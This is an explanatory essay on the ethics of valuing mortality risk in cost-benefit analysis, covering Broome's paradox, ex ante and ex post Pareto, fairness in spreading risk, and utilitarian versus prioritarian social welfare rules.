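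The EPA said its figures reflected what people would pay, not the value it placed on risks in different parts of the world. Broome replies that the figures were meant to guide decisions, and that adding them up without weights treats saving one Swiss person as 20 times as good as saving one Bangladeshi. The agency already gave every American life the same value regardless of income, which amounts to weighting within the United States. The Center on Global Energy Policy's *The Social Cost of Carbon Is Gone* reports that the government left the climate figures unweighted to keep them consistent with the other parts of its cost-benefit analyses, which Broome would weight as well.

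The federal government no longer uses the EPA's method. In May 2025 the White House official Jeffrey Clark told agencies in a memorandum, *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154* (2025), to stop putting a money value on greenhouse gas damage in almost all circumstances. The memorandum revoked a figure of $190 per ton of carbon dioxide, as Chemnick (2025) reports in *White House bars agencies from using social cost of carbon*. Where the law still requires an estimate, agencies must follow federal guidance from 2003 instead of the 2023 revision, which Broome had welcomed for allowing weights. Clark justified the change mainly by the uncertainty of the estimates, and did not mention the unequal values they assigned to lives in rich and poor countries.

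Broome proposes setting the weights so that a year of healthy life has the same value for everyone. If people in one country would pay $100,000 for such a year and people in another would pay $5,000, each dollar in the second country would count 20 times as much. The weight would apply to food, housing and everything else as well as to safety. If analysts raised only the value of poor people's lives, they would recommend spending on safety when those people would rather have other things. Broome admits that healthy years are not all equally good, but he thinks treating all dollars as equally valuable is a much worse approximation.

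The economists Marc Fleurbaey and James Hammitt object that counting a year of life the same for everyone would be unfair to people with few years left. Such people will give up a lot of other goods for more time, so their other goods would count for less. Broome replies that the later years of a long life are not worth more than the earlier ones. He agrees that it is unfair for people in poor countries to have shorter lives, but he thinks the remedy is to transfer resources to them, not to change the value of a healthy year.

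## Judging a policy by people's prospects or by its outcomes

Weighting the payments helps measure how much harm a project does, but it does not settle Buchanan and Faith's dispute with Broome over whether agreement given in ignorance can justify a project that officials know will leave somebody worse off. Mongin and Pivato (2018) explain that the Pareto principle has two versions, one that counts people's preferences before the uncertainty ends and one that counts them afterward. Suppose the project that kills one of 10,000 people yields $12 million, and officials share it equally. Everyone receives $1,200 for a risk they would have taken for $1,000, so everyone's prospects improve. But once Anna has died, the project has not made everybody better off.

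Under the ex ante Pareto principle, which is based on people's prospects, we should choose a policy if it offers everyone a better prospect than the alternatives do. This principle supports the project.

### What officials could say to Anna

Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012), in *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, reject ex ante Pareto but first give what they see as its natural defence. In Anna's case, officials could tell her that they weighed her small chance of death against the money as a guardian who cared only about her would have, and so did the best they could for her with the information they had. They would not be asking her to accept a loss for other people's benefit.

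Caspar Hare defends a similar view in *Should we wish well to all?* (2016). He argues that it is fine to act in one person's expected interests, and that dealing with a group can consist of dealing with many individuals. If officials may offer Anna $1,200 to accept a 1 in 10,000 risk of death, then apparently they may make the same offer to the other 9,999 people.

Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve test the defence with a case about two ten-year-old boys, Adam and Bill, who will soon go blind without treatment. A stranger, Teresa, can give both of them one of two medicines. The safe medicine leaves each boy with considerably impaired sight, with a utility of 0.8. The risky medicine preserves one boy's sight completely, for a utility of 1, and leaves the other's severely impaired, for a utility of 0.65. Each boy has an even chance of either result, so his expected utility from the risky medicine is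 (1 + 0.65)/2, or 0.825. Ex ante Pareto therefore favours the risky medicine.

Teresa cares about equality as well as total well-being. If she knew that Bill would do badly, she would choose the safe medicine, because sparing him the severe impairment matters more to her than raising the total from 1.6 to 1.65. She would make the same choice if she knew that Adam would do badly. So she already knows that, with full information, she would choose the safe medicine either way. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve hold that it is irrational for her to choose anything else.

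Appealing to a guardian is wrong for the same reasons. A guardian who knew more would represent a boy's interests better, and if the two guardians were fully informed, one would object to the risky medicine. Teresa cannot tell which one, but she knows she would side with him.

The case also bears on Hare's argument. If Adam were the only patient, full information might favour either medicine, and Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve would let Teresa follow his expected interests. Once Bill is added, whose luck is always the opposite of Adam's, she knows the final distribution in advance but not which boy will get which outcome. Hare's argument works only if she may ignore that knowledge because she doesn't know how either boy, considered alone, will fare.

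### How far this helps Broome

In every possible outcome of Anna's project, one person is dead and the compensation test fails. This does not by itself mean that officials should reject the project now, because Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve's principle concerns what officials would rightly choose with full information, and Broome denies that failing the test shows that a project is bad. Officials have to ask whether the benefits to 9,999 people justify one death. If they would approve the project knowing that Anna would die, and would do the same for any other person, they should approve it without knowing who will die. The argument supports Broome's claim that learning the name should not change the verdict, but it does not support assigning the death an infinite cost.

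It is also an objection to ex ante Pareto only for people who give extra weight to those who end up worst off. A utilitarian Teresa would choose the risky medicine in every outcome, because 1.65 is more than 1.6. In his 2022 lecture, Broome said there are good arguments for judging social value by the sum of people's well-being. If the 10,000 people are alike and would each be better off taking the risk for $1,200, the project raises that sum whoever dies. On this view, although the project doesn't benefit Anna, people's willingness to accept is good evidence that it does more good than harm.

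The argument also weakens when the number of deaths is uncertain. If 10,000 people run independent risks, everyone may survive and gain. Officials who would reject the project if they knew somebody would die would approve it if they knew nobody would, so full information would not always lead them to the same choice. Even a tiny chance that nobody dies prevents the principle from applying. Officials would then have to weigh the outcomes by their probabilities, which requires a fuller theory.

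Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve made their patients children so that respect for autonomy would not complicate the case. They think Teresa could still refuse if Adam and Bill were adults who both asked for the risky medicine, because the medicine is hers and refusing would not interfere with any choice the patients had a right to make. But these cases involve withholding a benefit, whereas Anna's project exposes people to a danger that they may have a right to refuse. Those people's consent could be necessary to justify the project even if it is not sufficient.

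In 2009 the US Preventive Services Task Force recommended against routine mammograms for women aged 40 to 49, because it judged that the expected harms to each woman slightly outweighed the expected benefits. Screening would have helped some women who would otherwise die early. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve accept that a doctor acting for one patient should not advise a test that is expected to make that patient worse off. But they think public officials also have a duty to the women who will fare worst, and might move resources to make screening safer even if this made every woman's prospects slightly worse.

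### Picking out the person who will die

So far, "everyone's prospect" has meant the prospect of each person identified by name. Mahtani (2017) argues in *The ex ante pareto principle* that a person's prospect can depend on how the decision-maker identifies that person. *Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle* develops the argument with the example of a doctor who has one dose of medicine and two patients, Alice and Belinda. The receptionist says that a Ms Smith has arrived and a Ms Jones is late, but the doctor does not know which of them is Alice.

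A full dose gives a patient 10 units of well-being, half a dose gives 4, and no dose gives 0. If the doctor treats whoever arrived first, Alice and Belinda each have an even chance of getting 10 or 0. That chance is worth 5, so it is better for both than splitting the dose. But if the doctor identifies the same two women by surname, Ms Smith is certain to get 10 and Ms Jones is certain to get 0, so splitting is better for Ms Jones. Ex ante Pareto therefore favours treating the first arrival only if the doctor identifies the women by first name.

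The same thing happens with Anna's project. If officials list the 10,000 people by name, each has $1,200 and a 1 in 10,000 chance of death. Officials could instead list "the person who will be killed", followed by the survivors in alphabetical order. They know that each description fits exactly one person and that the list leaves nobody out. The first person on this list is certain to die, so the project no longer improves everyone's prospect.

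Mahtani sees no neutral way to decide which list is right, and considers two ways to revise the principle. One would count a policy as better for everyone if it is better on at least one list. But one can nearly always construct a list that spreads the expected well-being evenly, so this version amounts to utilitarianism. The other, which Mahtani prefers, requires the policy to be better on every list. Anna's project does not meet this requirement. The stricter principle still applies when everyone shares the same fate, for example when two people will both get 9 or both get 0.

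Buchanan and Faith could answer that their test depends on actual agreement, and that people like Anna agree to a contract as themselves, not as "the person who will be killed". Mahtani's argument therefore damages a defence based on prospects more than one based on consent.

Broome's position also has a difficulty, because the description has to fit somebody, and perhaps nothing yet settles who will die on a planned road. If officials cancel the road, nothing may ever settle whom it would have killed. *Obligations to Merely Statistical People* (Hare 2012) begins with cases in which one person wrongs another, such as by ignoring an S.O.S. If nothing settles whom a road will kill, it is hard to say whom officials wrong in this way by approving it.

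That would weaken the claim that officials are betraying a particular person, but it would not weaken Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve's argument. Fleurbaey (2009) points out in *Assessing risky social situations* that an impartial official who already knows the final distribution learns nothing relevant from the names.

### Fairness in spreading risk

There may still be a reason to prefer a project whose victim is unknown. In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond compared giving a prize to one of two people outright with tossing a coin for it. One person gets the prize either way, but Diamond thought the coin toss was better because it gives both a chance. By the same reasoning, a project that kills one of 10,000 people at random is fairer than one that kills a particular person, although each causes one death. This would justify treating the two projects differently without assigning an infinite cost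 to either death.

Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve distinguish two explanations of why equal chances are fair. The first is that they only prevent favouritism, in which case they add nothing once everyone knows that the officials are impartial. The second is that a chance is itself a share of something valuable, which even the loser has had. On that view, a full description of the outcome should include that Anna had the same chance as everyone else, and this could make the project the better choice. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve do not choose between the explanations.

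They note, however, that a real chance may contribute more to fairness than one that only reflects ignorance. If so, the patients whose names are in the sealed box gain little fairness from the uncertainty, because their fate was settled before anyone decided to close the treatment centre. Road users may have a real chance of escaping, so the uncertainty that makes it hard to say whom a road will kill may also make the risk fairer.

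Broome agrees with Diamond that spreading a risk can be fairer, but wants officials to count fairness separately from goodness. He gives the example of a health service that cannot treat everyone. It would do more good by saving people who are otherwise healthy, but this would be unfair to those who already have other illnesses. Broome thinks officials should admit that saving otherwise healthy people does more good, and recognise that fairness is sometimes a reason not to do the most good.

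Broome criticises the UK National Radiological Protection Board for confusing the two. In 1982 the board used compensating variations to value the harm from radiation leaks. For a given number of deaths, it much preferred them to be spread across the country rather than concentrated among a nuclear plant's neighbours, because the compensation people require rises faster than their risk. Broome thinks this preference may be fair but calls the board's reason for it specious, since he says compensation has nothing to do with fairness.

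The earlier two-person model supports him, because risk-averse people's equivalent variations fall when one person bears the whole risk. If the board had used that measure, it could have favoured concentrating the danger on the neighbours.

### When everyone prefers the worse option

Broome (1999), in *Ethics out of Economics*, considers a different case in which everybody agrees to something bad. A river is certain to flood one side of a valley and ruin half the farmers. The other half will grow rich with their competitors gone. Flood works would prevent this and leave everyone modestly prosperous, and Broome asks the reader to adjust the details until building them is clearly better.

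Suppose ruin is worth 0, modest prosperity 60 and riches 100, and every farmer is optimistic enough to think there is an 80% chance that the river will flood the other side. Each expects 80 without the works and so opposes them, but the average farmer will in fact get 50. None of the farmers has made a mistake in reasoning, since Broome assumes that a flood of this kind has no objectively correct probability.

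Broome is still "inclined to think the works should not be done", because a democracy should respect a unanimous choice. He sees no contradiction in this, since what a government ought to do can differ from what is best. He also denies that leaving the river alone is better for everyone. Whatever probability an observer assigns to a flood on the left, the farmers on at least one side would be better off with the works.

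The 10,000 people in Anna's project do not have this problem, because they agree about the odds and the odds are correct. If the farmers' agreement is a reason to leave the river alone, the agreement of the 10,000 is at least as good a reason to let the project go ahead. Broome could concede this to Buchanan and Faith and still insist that the agreement does not show that the project is good or that the death costs $10 million, which is what the compensation test was meant to show.

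### Adding up well-being instead of money

Instead of the compensation test, officials can judge a project with a social welfare function, a rule that combines everyone's well-being into one ranking. Hammitt and Treich report that in 1982 the economist Alistair Ulph blamed Broome's paradox on the use of a utilitarian function. Their own model counts against this explanation, because total expected well-being was the same whether or not people knew who was in danger.

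Adler, in *Social Welfare Functions and Health Policy*, explains prioritarianism, the main alternative to utilitarianism. A utilitarian adds up people's well-being. A prioritarian first transforms each person's well-being so that a gain counts for more the worse off the person is. If the transformation is the square root, for example, raising someone's well-being from 0 to 1 adds 1 to the total, while raising it from 100 to 101 adds only about 0.05.

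Prioritarians then have to decide when to apply the transformation. The ex ante version applies it to each person's expected well-being, and the ex post version applies it to how each person actually fares and then averages over the possible outcomes. Let p be a person's chance of survival, u their well-being if they live, and f the transformation, with death counting as 0. The person's contribution to the total is:

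Utilitarian: p × u

Ex ante prioritarian: f(p × u)

Ex post prioritarian: p × f(u) + (1 − p) × f(0)

Adler, Hammitt and Treich (2013), in *The Social Value of Mortality Risk Reduction*, compare these rules with the value of a statistical life and examine how each depends on a person's wealth and existing risk. For a utilitarian, cutting anyone's risk by one percentage point is worth 0.01 × u, whatever their existing risk, so a person whose life is four times as good counts four times as much. With the square root, the ex post rule reduces that ratio to two and also ignores existing risk, while the ex ante rule gives priority to people in danger. Under the ex ante rule, raising someone's chance of survival from 50% to 51% counts about 40% more than raising it from 99% to 100%.

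The rules also differ over Anna's project. Suppose all 10,000 people have a well-being of 100 and the project would give each survivor a little more. The table shows the smallest gain per survivor that would make the project worthwhile. Both prioritarian rules use the square root.

| Rule | Victim unknown | Victim known |
|---|---:|---:|
| Utilitarian | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Ex ante prioritarian | 0.010 | 0.020 |
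| Ex post prioritarian | 0.020 | 0.020 |

If the project offers a gain of 0.015, an ex ante prioritarian will approve it while the victim is unknown and reject it once the victim is known. This reproduces Broome's paradox without money or infinite costs. Utilitarians and ex post prioritarians disagree about whether the gain is large enough, but neither change their answer when they learn who will die.

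Each rule has a drawback. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved that a rule that ranks policies by their expected social value and respects ex ante Pareto must add up people's well-being, possibly with a fixed weight for each person. Prioritarians therefore have to give up one of the two conditions. Fleurbaey objects that an ex ante rule can treat climate change as harmless if each region has an equal chance of gaining or losing, even though the resulting inequality would be a disaster either way. The ex post rule can override people's preferences even when no inequality is possible. Suppose two people will either both get 9 or both get 0, with even chances, so each expects 4.5. If the ex post rule uses the square root of well-being, it favours giving both of them 4 for certain.

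Fleurbaey proposes a rule that avoids both problems. For each possible outcome, officials find the level of well-being that, if everybody had it, would be just as good as the outcome itself. They then average those levels over the possible outcomes. When everyone shares the same fate, this gives the same answer as using people's own expectations. When it is certain that somebody will lose, the rule takes the inequality into account.

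The rule also distinguishes between risks that the other three treat alike. Suppose two people each have a well-being of 100 and a 50% risk of death. With the square root, the loss is 75 if it is certain that exactly one will die, 62.5 if their risks are independent, and 50 if they will either both live or both die. Fleurbaey finds it intuitive that a hazard certain to kill someone is worse than one that may spare everybody. He admits that preferring the hazard that kills everyone or no one is less intuitive, but he attributes this to a fear of catastrophe, which he considers mistaken because such a hazard gives the best chance that nobody dies.

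Under this rule, officials valuing a risk must consider how well off other people are, not just those who face it, possibly including people who are already dead. Fleurbaey suggests this is less strange than it sounds, because it would discourage the living from taking risks that might leave future generations worse off than their ancestors.
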